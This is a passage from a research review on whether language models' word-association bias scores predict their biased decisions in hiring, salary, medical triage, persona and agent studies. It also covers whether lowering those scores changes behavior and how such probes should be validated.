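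## What do language models do in realistic and agentic decisions?

In recent hiring audits where two applications differ only in the name, most language models released since 2024 slightly favor Black and female applicants or show no average gap, although their word associations would suggest otherwise. Decisions follow stereotypes more closely when models estimate salaries, respond to a dialect or play the part of someone from a particular group. Few studies gave the same models both an association test and a realistic decision, so most comparisons combine associations from one study with decisions from another.

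Those comparisons require predictions based on the association scores. Bai and colleagues' average score of 0.36 for gender and career suggests that models would favor men for jobs. For race, the high score for the words "black" and "white" suggests that models would favor White applicants, but the near-zero scores for names suggest that they would favor neither group.

Forecasting the size of a bias is harder, since researchers have no standard way to convert an association score into a hiring gap. The closest is Bai and colleagues' equation for GPT-4. At a score of 0.36, it predicts a stereotyped decision about 69 percent of the time, but it applies only to a forced choice made right after the word test.

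### Matched applications

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested the effect of race in fourteen models and of gender in thirteen. The researchers used about 6,000 real American job postings and invented pairs of candidates who had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to offering that candidate a phone interview.

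GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large American employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. The preference for Black names is the opposite of what associations with the words "black" and "white" would suggest.

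Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 0.46 on Apsel and Jones's association tests, favored women by 0.53 points in the hiring audit and showed no clear racial gap. One model cannot establish a correlation, but a company that rejected this model for its association score would have acted on a false positive, at least for this task.

A small gap in percentage points can be large relative to a low approval rate. Claude 3 Haiku approved about 25 percent of candidates, so its 5.80-point gap means it approved roughly 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, a ratio just below the four-fifths threshold.

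Average gaps can also hide changes in individual decisions. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear racial gap on average, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs, or 7 percent. The decision favored the White name in 871 of these pairs and the Black name in 904. Something about the names, or leftover randomness in the model, changed these outcomes.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used applications built from freelancers' profiles on Malt, a European online marketplace. Average discrimination against minority groups was minimal, but here too the average hid a difference: the weight that a model gave to qualifications such as skills and experience varied between demographic groups.

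A model's racial gap also poorly predicts its gender gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that the two are positively correlated, and in its published figures the correlation across thirteen models is about 0.31. But the positive correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model to favor both White and male candidates. Without it, the correlation is about −0.07, so a single score for a model's overall bias could not have predicted both gaps.

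Results also depend on how much information the prompt contains. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. The resulting bias favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, far more than most gaps in the audit with short prompts.

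Gaebler and colleagues' 2024 audit of how models assessed applicants for teaching jobs is harder to use because later papers describe its results differently. Keita and colleagues report that it found moderate race and gender disparities. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found no significant differences for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3. Neither summary gives the direction of any disparity to compare with the models' associations.

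### Forced choices and ties

Bai and colleagues' decision task is closer to choosing between two applicants than to judging one at a time. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés with the same relevant qualifications. The résumés differed in wording and in signs of race and gender, such as names or an award from a professional association for Black women.

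When the models had to choose, they generally selected White men least often. This pattern was weaker or reversed for one job, a sales role for German speakers, and GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The equation for GPT-4 predicts that men would win about 69 percent of choices between a man and a woman, which is the opposite of the general result.

Castleman and colleagues also let the models decline to choose, which was the correct response when candidates were equally qualified. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99 percent of the time and GPT-5 declined 98 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B declined only 18 percent. A preference found in forced choices may have little effect when a model can decline to choose.

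Declining to choose can also be a sign of poor judgment. Llama 3.3 70B recognized 96 percent of the ties between software engineering candidates, but when one candidate had a single extra qualification, it picked the better one only 44 to 50 percent of the time. Almost all its errors were refusals to choose. An audit of only equal candidates would have made this model seem better at screening than it was.

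*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) claims more broadly in its subtitle that the effects of the audit instrument "rival demographic bias". If so, researchers who want to validate an association test must first decide which audit's result it should predict.

### Salaries

Keita and colleagues found a bias that does match the gender stereotype. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

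Some of that gap came from descriptions that Keita and colleagues had added to make the résumés more realistic. Men's versions used words like "decisive", and women's used words like "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers swapped the descriptions while keeping the names, and vice versa:

- A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three of the four models in the recruiter role. In the expert role, they clearly raised it in only one.
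- The male-typed descriptions raised the estimate in every model and role, by 1.0 to 2.9 percent.

The first effect is the cleaner evidence of gender bias, because "decisive" could be relevant to a job.

The direction of a bias may also differ between two decisions about the same applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, DeepSeek-V3.1 approved women for interviews 2.12 points more often than men, while the DeepSeek model in the salary experiment gave higher estimates for men's names in the recruiter role. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but one model could plausibly show both biases. An employer using it could interview more women but offer them lower salaries, and an association between men and careers would predict only the lower salaries.

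The salary gap usually widened when Keita and colleagues told the models to base the estimate on the name only, even though the prompt still contained the whole application. With Mistral in the recruiter role, the gap rose from $2,088 to $4,846. The correspondence principle may explain this, because judging someone by name is closer to an association test than judging a full résumé is. The researchers caution that the instruction may also have encouraged the models to use gender.

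### Dialect and other differences in language

The best-known evidence that models' covert associations match their decisions comes from a 2024 paper by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They compared models' responses to text in African American English and standard American English without stating the speaker's race. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits, suggested less prestigious jobs for them and more often favored convicting them in hypothetical trials.

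The study used the same cue, a dialect, to measure both associations and decisions. This may explain why the two agreed, while association tests based on names often don't match hiring decisions. The agreement is mainly between averages, though, so it does not show that a company could use association scores to choose the least discriminatory model. The study also tested no models newer than GPT-4.

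*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) used a different experiment and also found differences when the models saw no names. The researchers removed names and places from transcripts of practice interviews with job seekers in India and the UK, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate them. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated the UK candidates' suitability for hiring 0.44 points higher on average, even after adjustment for features such as sentence length and vocabulary.

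When Rao and colleagues put names back into the Indian transcripts to signal gender, caste or region, the ratings did not reliably change. An association test based on those names would therefore have tested a cue that had little effect on the ratings. The gap between countries is also not clear evidence of bias. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older and may have had more experience to talk about. Errors in the automatic transcription of Indian accents could also have lowered the Indian ratings.

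Anzenberg and colleagues found racial differences in GPT-4o's scores for about 10,000 real applications, even after masking names and other personal details. GPT-4o scored 59 percent of Native American candidates and 77 percent of Asian candidates at or above its cutoff, a ratio of 0.77. The rates for women and men were almost identical. The candidates had different résumés, so differences in qualifications may explain some of the gap. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring system that performed better in their comparison. Still, a test that pairs names with words cannot measure bias that enters through the rest of a résumé.

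### Medical appointments

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* allows a more direct comparison because the seven models that took the word test also chose which of two patients should go first in a clinic's queue. The researchers showed each of 100 pairs in both orders so that any tendency to choose the first patient listed would cancel out.

Most models gave transgender patients lower priority than other patients for five of the eight services, including gynecology, mastectomy and prostate care. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave them higher priority for the other three (HIV care, testing for sexually transmitted infections and mental health care), although the models' negative associations suggest that transgender patients would get lower priority for all eight.

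The models' explanations suggest that even the five matches had little to do with a general dislike. GPT-4o's stated reason for choosing a cisgender woman for gynecology was that she fit the clinic's typical patients, although the transgender man might have needed the same care. Its stated reason for choosing a transgender patient in the mental health queue was that transgender people often face particular difficulties. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but both point to beliefs about who needs which service.

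A patient placed first in the queue benefits even if a stereotype was the reason. A validation study would therefore need to specify whether it counts unequal access or stereotyped reasoning as bias. Asking for an explanation reduced the preference for cisgender patients in some models but did not make the HIV and mental health decisions more even. When asked directly, the models had answered that they would treat both patients equally.

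### When the model plays a person

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) examined what they call language agents. A model invents a person from a given group and then decides what that person would do, but it does not make decisions about other people. In one scenario, it plays Clara, a woman who has received a flood warning and must choose whether to evacuate.

The other scenarios were about joining a protest against official advice, sharing a negative article about a political opponent, and training as an astronaut or a plumber. Each of six models invented 100 people for every group in every scenario. The groups covered three gender identities, six races or ethnicities and five political ideologies, for a total of 5,600 decisions per model.

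Li and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a choice. For GPT-4o, the gap averaged 55 percentage points and was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of scenario and group type. Of 100 Asian characters, 99 stayed away from the protest, while every Black and Native American character joined it. Of 200 conservative characters, 198 chose to become plumbers.

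These results show how a model portrays people, which may differ from how it treats them. A model that imagines Black people as protesters may still judge Black job applicants fairly. The portrayals would matter if, for instance, a government used the model's characters to predict how the public would respond to a flood warning.

The prompts also encouraged differences between the characters. The prompt for Clara's description included a question about how likely she was to evacuate. The description could therefore contain her decision before the flood warning arrived, much as the word pairs in Bai and colleagues' combined prompt could influence the choice that followed. When Li and colleagues removed the descriptions, or had the model write them without that question, GPT-4o's gender and racial gaps in the flood scenario were no longer significant.

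Li and colleagues contrast the characters' actions with the models' answers to direct questions. When a model was asked which group a person who evacuated most likely belonged to, it could answer "unknown". GPT-4o showed significant bias on these questions in only one of the 12 combinations. The characters had no such option, so this difference in format may explain part of the contrast.

The portrayals were also inconsistent. On average, 73 percent of the characters defined by gender evacuated, but almost none of the conservative ones did, even though a group defined by gender should include conservatives. GPT-4o seems to have exaggerated whichever trait the prompt mentioned. But the differences were often in a realistic direction. They matched all six predictions that Li and colleagues drew from more than one study of people, including the prediction that women evacuate more often than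 men.

Li and colleagues did not give the models an association test. Such a test might predict portrayals better than it predicts hiring decisions, because a model has little besides the group to go on both when it takes the test and when it writes a portrayal.

### Biases that a model learns on the job

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can develop biases about invented groups. Using a method from psychology, the researchers had models assign tasks to members of these groups. The groups did not differ, but the models came to give them very different tasks.

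The likely cause is too little exploration. Suppose Reds and Blues each succeed at 80 percent of repairs and 80 percent of accounting tasks. A model happens to give its first Red worker a repair and its first Blue worker an accounting task, and both succeed. If it sticks with what worked, Reds will keep doing repairs and Blues will keep doing accounting. Most of those tasks will succeed, but the model will never get the results that would show the groups are equally good at both.

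The models' assignments were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse. Most attempts to reduce the unfairness had limited effect, but the models reliably became fairer when given an explicit incentive to explore.

An association test given beforehand could not have predicted which group would get which task, because the models had no earlier associations with the invented groups. An agent that screens job applicants for months and keeps notes on who did well could likewise develop a bias about real groups that an earlier test would not predict. Repeating the test might detect the new bias, but only if the test included the agent's notes.

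### How much evidence is there about agents?

There is very little evidence about agents that use tools. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether models discriminate when they act. They used 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. Names signaled whether each person was a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, while others told the model to imagine a panel discussion or let it request more information. But each decision was a single response, and a model that requested information never received any.

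Morla and colleagues also found an error in how their own earlier draft had measured bias. They had compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. A spread across six numbers is usually larger than the difference between two, even if all of them are pure noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then on average:

- difference between two scores = 1.128σ
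- gap between the highest and lowest of six scores = 2.534σ

The second is about 2.25 times the first, so a completely fair model would appear to have a bias more than twice as large as the noise. The draft had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. The spread exceeded the noise in 32 of 40 comparisons with the uncorrected method and in 10 after correction.

This problem affects any study that reports the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, if half the characters evacuated, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 13 percentage points between the highest and lowest of six groups of 100. They accounted for this by simulating chance gaps, and most of the gaps they observed were far larger.

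After the correction, Morla and colleagues used a separate test to check whether some groups consistently scored higher than others. Some groups did in four of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, all in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant differences in lending or triage, where they had only half as many profiles as in hiring. Prompts that gave the model a more active role did not consistently increase the differences.

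Other research on agents also doesn't compare association scores with what agents do when they can search files, send messages or book interviews. Morla and colleagues note that standard tests of agents, such as WebArena, measure ability without varying anyone's demographic group. They also cite a simulation of credit scoring by several agents in which bias emerged that the researchers could not attribute to any one agent. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) audits simulated hiring by groups of agents for unfair reasoning, such as treating missing information as suspicious for only some candidates.

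### Do the decisions match the associations?

The table compares each result with the simplest forecast from word associations. For hiring, the forecast is that models favor men and White people.

| Study | Observed bias | Direction compared with associations | Did it measure both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo | about 2 points in favor of White and male candidates | same | no |
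| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, later models | up to 3.0 points for Black candidates and 5.8 for women; some no clear gap | opposite or no gap | no |
| Karvonen and Marks | up to 12 points for Black and female candidates | opposite | no |
| Castleman and colleagues | White men generally chosen least; GPT-5 nearly even | mostly opposite | no |
| Keita and colleagues | salaries 1.0–2.8% higher for male versions | same for gender | no |
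| Hofmann and colleagues | worse job and court outcomes for African American English | same | yes |
| Rao and colleagues | UK speakers 0.44 points higher out of 5 | no matching association test | no |
| Anzenberg and colleagues | lowest racial group's rate 0.77 of the highest for GPT-4o | unclear, since names were hidden | no |
| *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* | preference depends on the service | same for five services, opposite for three in several models | yes |
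| Li and colleagues | average gap of 55 points in GPT-4o's portrayals | often fits stereotypes | no |
| Wu and colleagues | unequal tasks for invented groups | no forecast possible | no |
| Morla and colleagues | White men 1.4–2.7 points lower out of 100 in four hiring results | opposite | no |

None of these studies tests whether stronger associations go with larger biases in decisions, so the table can only compare directions.

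Developers' efforts to prevent discrimination could plausibly explain the reversed hiring gaps. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI's models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* went from favoring White names (GPT-3.5-turbo) to slightly favoring Black ones (GPT-4o-mini) to no clear gap (GPT-5.4-mini). Castleman and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may have overcorrected. But both studies compared finished models, which differ in much more than their fairness training. To isolate the effect of that training, researchers would have to test the same model before and after it.

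## When the score is lowered, does behavior change?

Researchers can lower implicit test scores in both people and language models, but have little evidence that doing so changes behavior. In people, scores dropped so little that behavior would hardly have changed even if the associations caused it. In some language models, reasoning before answering goes with a score about two-thirds lower, but the study that found this did not measure decisions. So a developer who retrains a model until it passes an association test can't assume the model has become fairer.

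### Changing people's scores

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 experiments with 87,418 participants. Each experiment compared at least two procedures and gave participants an IAT or another implicit test. In one procedure, for example, participants saw pictures of admired Black people and disliked White people. In another, they took the perspective of a Black person. Almost two-thirds of the experiments concerned relations between groups, and the rest covered subjects such as health and personality.

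The team used a network meta-analysis, which can compare procedures that no single experiment has compared. For example, if pictures lower scores by 0.3 relative to doing nothing, and a story lowers them by 0.1, pictures should lower scores by 0.2 more than the story does.

Procedures that countered an association directly, like the pictures, and indirect ones, like perspective taking, both lowered scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Giving people a goal, such as avoiding prejudice, lowered scores by 0.29, but this category includes studies in which researchers told participants to fake their results. On the gender–career IAT, where the standard deviation is about 0.35, a drop of 0.23 standard deviations would take a person's D score from 0.38 to 0.30. The real effects may be smaller, because the less precise studies found larger changes, which often means that studies with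 disappointing results are missing.

Only 94 of the 571 samples included a measure of behavior. Direct procedures reduced biased behavior by 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.20. Indirect procedures and goals had no statistically significant effect on behavior. Threats to a person's identity, such as the risk of confirming a negative stereotype, shifted behavior by 0.39 standard deviations but barely changed implicit scores, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The 0.39 estimate comes from only six procedures.

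Forscher and colleagues also ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a procedure's effect on behavior passes through the test score. It multiplies the procedure's effect on the score by the score's relationship with behavior after accounting for the procedure. In the 63 samples with enough data, the result was indistinguishable from zero for every kind of procedure.

### Were the experiments too weak?

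These results are weaker evidence against a causal link than they seem. In the same experiments, implicit scores and behavior correlated at only 0.09. If this whole correlation were causal, lowering scores by 0.23 standard deviations would change behavior by 0.23 × 0.09, or about 0.02 standard deviations. If the tests have a reliability of 0.50, correcting for their noise doubles this to about 0.04. A single experiment would need nearly 20,000 participants to detect an effect of 0.04 reliably. The indirect effect in the mediation analysis would also be small, at about 0.01.

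So the experiments can't distinguish a weak effect of implicit bias on behavior from no effect. They do rule out the idea that a brief exercise to reduce implicit bias will noticeably reduce discrimination.

The procedures were also short, and only 17 samples (3 percent) had more than one session. Only 38 tested people again after a delay. In Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?*, a roundtable on an earlier version of the meta-analysis, the philosopher Michael Brownstein argued that researchers had hardly attempted the crucial studies, which would produce a lasting change in people's associations and then follow their behavior. He also pointed out that some of the "behavior" was stated intentions or answers about hypothetical situations. Forscher and colleagues add that many studies recorded a single act, which is a noisy measure of how someone usually behaves.

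However, lasting change is hard to produce. In *A Diffusion Model Approach for Understanding the Impact of 17 Interventions*, Röhner and Lai (2021) reanalyzed six studies of the race IAT with 23,342 participants. Nine interventions had lowered scores immediately, but none of their effects lasted more than a couple of days. These exercises were also brief, so longer training might work better.

Röhner and Lai also examined what had changed when scores fell. Their statistical model treats each response as the result of gathering evidence until there is enough to press a key. People can be slow because the evidence comes in slowly, as when a word seems to belong with the wrong group, or because they are cautious and wait for more evidence before answering. Only the first kind of slowness is thought to reflect associations. The successful interventions changed how easily people sorted the words,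 but they also removed a difference in caution between the congruent and incongruent blocks. Part of the drop in scores may therefore reflect a change in how people approached the test. An editorial, *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, lists other influences on scores, including people's ability to overcome a biased association while sorting.

Two other philosophers in the Brains Blog roundtable drew different conclusions. Edouard Machery saw little or no evidence that whatever the IAT measures causes biased behavior, and thought it irresponsible to build theories on the test. Jules Holroyd pointed out that changing people's explicit beliefs often fails to change their behavior too, and preferred policies such as anonymous grading, which can prevent discrimination without changing anyone's associations.

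Forscher and colleagues consider the possibility that associations don't cause behavior. On this view, they are a "scar" left by a social environment that keeps pairing certain ideas, and the same environment separately produces discrimination. Lowering the test score would then not change behavior, though the score could still help predict it, just as life expectancy helps predict other things about a population without causing them.

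Whether lowering the score changes behavior is not settled. In two experiments from 2012, with 732 and 621 people, researchers attributed new policy proposals to either Democrats or Republicans. Participants' implicit attitudes to the proposals accounted for the effect of the party label on their reported attitudes, both immediately and five days later. However, the experiments measured opinions rather than actions, and the attitudes were new. Old associations may be harder to change, or may matter less.

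### A common cause in the training text

With language models, researchers can test for a common cause more directly, because they can alter a model and its training data separately. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) did this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a small model from 2019. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the model linked "she" and "he" with each of 28 occupations. These associations correlated at 0.43 with the gender gaps in the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

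Steed and colleagues weakened a model's gender associations, but the gaps barely changed. If the associations had caused the gaps, the gaps should have narrowed. The researchers used a standard method that finds the directions in a model's vectors that correspond to gender and subtracts them. Afterward, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". When the researchers subtracted 50 times the usual amount, the pattern of gaps across occupations still correlated at 0.96 with the original pattern. The correlation was 0.93 when they started from a model with random weights, which had learned nothing before fine-tuning.

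The fine-tuning biographies explained most of the original correlation. Occupations with more women in the biographies had gaps more favorable to women. RoBERTa's associations were correlated with these gaps because its pretraining text came from the same culture as the biographies and contained similar stereotypes.

The share of women in each occupation predicted the gaps well, so Steed and colleagues removed biographies to even out the numbers of women and men. The gaps again stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after the change. The share of women was apparently a proxy for something else, such as differences in how people write about female and male surgeons.

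The results were slightly different for a second task, flagging toxic comments. Adding random noise to the model's word vectors modestly reduced the typical bias against comments that mentioned particular groups, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink. Steed and colleagues also cite a more positive result from Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021). In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a first round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias helped reduce it in later tasks as well.

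These findings apply less well to chatbots. A company that uses a chatbot to screen résumés usually prompts it without fine-tuning it, so no second set of data overwrites what the model learned before. Changing the model's associations could therefore affect its decisions more than it did in RoBERTa.

### Scores with and without reasoning

Apsel and Jones found a much larger drop in scores than any reported in research on people. They gave models the Word Association Test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

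| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.589 | 0.181 | a setting in Claude Opus 4.1 |
| OpenAI | 0.413 | 0.130 | the model, from GPT-4.1 to o3 |
| Google | 0.519 | 0.491 | a setting in Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Meta | 0.462 | 0.461 | the prompt for Llama 3.3 70B |

The Claude result is the clearest because only the reasoning setting changed. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so their training could explain some or all of the difference. For Gemini and Llama, reasoning made almost no difference on average.

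Reasoning might lower scores by disrupting associations in general. To test this, Apsel and Jones used words that seem neutral but usually appear near positive or negative words. People write about causing damage and restoring peace, so "cause" has negative associations and "restore" has positive ones. Models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this tendency. In the GPT and Claude comparisons, the tendency increased slightly, though not significantly.

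Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets a model apply values from its training, which covers racial stereotypes but not the word "cause". The results for different stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning reduced scores most for the well-known stereotypes, first those linking race with guilt and then those linking gender with career. It had almost no effect for skin tone or weight, where the prompts used words such as "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" that often describe things other than people.

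If that is right, Claude may have kept its associations and merely stopped using them on the test. Other evidence shows that models can recognize what such a test is about. In Lee and Lai's study of reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes mentioned the IAT by name. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to assign family and career words to Sara or John, and it gave Sara every family word and John every career word. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Hills repeated the exchange more than ten times with similar results and found comparable behavior in three other models.

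ChatGPT's reply came after the word pairs, so it doesn't show that the model had detected the stereotype while sorting, only that one short question was enough to bring it up. Reasoning before the answer may have the same effect. Whether it also makes decisions fairer would then depend on whether the model detects a possible stereotype in the decision. The subject is fairly obvious from a list of family and career words with a man's and a woman's name to choose from, but not from a single résumé with a woman's name at the top.

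Apsel and Jones did not test any decisions, and they call for research on how the scores relate to real outcomes. If the association does cause the decision, and Bai and colleagues' equation for GPT-4 also holds for Claude, a drop in the score from 0.589 to 0.181 would reduce stereotyped decisions from roughly 74 percent to 65 percent. Most of the bias would remain, because the equation predicts 61 percent even at a score of zero. In the study of clinic queues, asking models to explain their choices made only some of the decisions more even.

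### When training raises the score

Training can also move an implicit score and an explicit one in opposite directions. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after *alignment*, the later training that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harmful answers. The explicit test measured how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit test, the model paired the words itself.

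| Test | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Random pairing would score 50 percent on the second test. Alignment therefore nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit one much stronger. But when Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model followed the stereotype only 38.5 percent of the time.

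The researchers suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colors. To test this, they copied the internal activity that these words produced in the smaller Llama 3 8B and inserted it into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color. Activity from the aligned model made "color" the more likely answer, by about as much as when the original prompt had said it was about color. Activity from the names made "race" more likely. In the version without alignment, the two answers were nearly equally likely.

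Sun and colleagues infer that alignment trained the model to avoid racial stereotypes but also made it less likely to detect race in an ambiguous prompt, so its safety training had no effect on such prompts. This would also explain why Bai and colleagues found a high average score for the words "black" and "white" but a score near zero for names.

They tested the explanation by making the aligned 8B model treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. Replacing its internal activity with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the rate of stereotyped pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Fine-tuning lowered it more. They trained either the early or the late layers on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race. They then tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped guesses.

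| Version of Llama 3 8B | Stereotyped pairings | Explicit bias | Biased answers on BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% |
| Late layers fine-tuned | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% |
| Early layers fine-tuned | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% |

All three measures fell together, as we would expect if the implicit test measured a cause of the other biases. But many of the fine-tuning answers were about racial inequality, for example at work, and could have affected each measure separately. The model with altered late layers failed to give a clear answer 17.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent, which could explain its small improvement on BBQ. The model with altered early layers failed to give one only 3.7 percent of the time, too rarely to explain a 20-point drop.

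BBQ is still a test of stereotypes, and Sun and colleagues did not study hiring or other decisions about people. Their intervention succeeded by making the model *more* aware of race. In a hiring task, where names already signal race, that might make no difference, help the model avoid a bias, or lead it to favor one group. The aligned 70B model's score of 91.4 percent is also hard to interpret. A developer who saw only that score would conclude that alignment had made the model more prejudiced, but the result with names, which also appear on résumés, gives no sign of a bias against Black people.

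### What would show that a probe measures a cause?

An experiment would have to change a model's association without training the decision directly, then measure the decision in a separate conversation. The table shows what should happen to a hiring gap that favors men, depending on whether the association between men and careers helps cause it.

| Change to the model | If the association is a cause | If it is not |
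|---|---|---|
| Weaken the association | gap shrinks | gap stays the same |
| Strengthen the association | gap grows | gap stays the same |
| Train balanced answers to the test's word lists only | gap stays the same | gap stays the same |

The last row describes a likely mistake. A developer who trains a model on the test's own words may lower its score without changing the association, and an unchanged hiring gap would then not show whether the association causes the gap. Retesting the model with new words and phrasings would help detect this. If the association does cause the gap, a larger change in the association should produce a larger change in the gap. Researchers would also need a comparison model with equally extensive but unrelated changes, because almost any retraining can make a model more cautious or less competent.

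Apsel and Jones's method offers an easy first test. Researchers could give Claude the same hiring decisions with reasoning on and off, and check whether decisions change most for the stereotypes whose scores fall most. A match would not prove that the lower scores caused the change, since reasoning could improve the decisions in other ways. But if the scores fell by two-thirds and the decisions stayed the same, that would show that lowering the score is not enough to make the model fairer.

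Katô and Miyao's experiment on older word vectors is the closest existing match to the pattern in the table. Strengthening or weakening the link between "she" and certain occupations also changed the pronoun errors, so the association contributed to the behavior in that narrow task. It was not the only cause, because some bias remained even at an association score of zero.

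## How should a probe be validated before anyone relies on it?

Before a company or regulator relies on a probe, researchers should test it on models that weren't used to design it and show that its scores predict those models' decisions in separate conversations. They should also show that the scores improve predictions based on a short trial of the task itself. None of the studies described so far meets all of these conditions.

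Many of the requirements come from the debate over the IAT, which showed the problems with small samples and with behavior only loosely matched to the test, but they need adapting for models. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed for AI, argues that researchers calibrate a psychological test on a particular population and have to validate it again before using it on another. With language models, it isn't obvious what the members of the population are.

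### One person, a crowd or someone new each time?

Psychologists validate a test by comparing the results of many people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) raises the question of what corresponds to a person when GPT-4 takes the test. GPT-4 could correspond to one person whose answers vary a little, or to a population, with each answer coming from a different member.

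Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each model as one individual. Each model then has one test score and one level of bias, and researchers correlate the two across models. A company choosing between models needs this correlation.

Researchers who treat a model as a crowd need a way to pick out its members. They usually tell the model to answer as various people, or *personas*, and correlate the personas' scores with their decisions. The result could help a company choose instructions for a model it already uses. But Jung and colleagues warn that the result may depend on which personas the researchers choose. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) adds that characters simulated on one model are not independent, so the finding applies only to that model. Researchers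 could instead average over the crowd, as the bias-of-crowds theory does with a city's residents, but each model would then contribute a single data point and they would be comparing models again.

Bai and colleagues in effect treated each of 617 conversations with GPT-4 as a separate participant. The correlation they found matters to someone who can give the test and ask for the decision in the same conversation.

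| If a model is | Correlate scores and decisions across | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| one person | models | choosing a model |
| a crowd | personas or instructions within a model | choosing instructions for that model |
| a new person in each conversation | conversations with a model | checking one conversation before acting on its decision |

Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, concludes that models fit neither the statistics of individuals nor those of populations, so researchers have to justify their choice each time. The choice also determines the sample size. Suppose a team tests 20 models in 500 conversations each. For a claim about which models discriminate more, the sample is 20 and not 10,000, because conversations with the same model resemble one another. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a standard formula for the information lost to such repetition:

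design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of answers per model and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model. If n is 500 and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.5, or 250.5. For estimating an overall average, the 10,000 conversations then give about as much information as 40 independent ones.

Statistical corrections for this work poorly with few models. According to *GYROval*, tests on panels of 11 to 20 models can produce false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time instead of the intended 5. When the question is about models, Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends averaging each model's answers and analyzing the averages as a simpler first choice.

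### Repetition removes only some of the error

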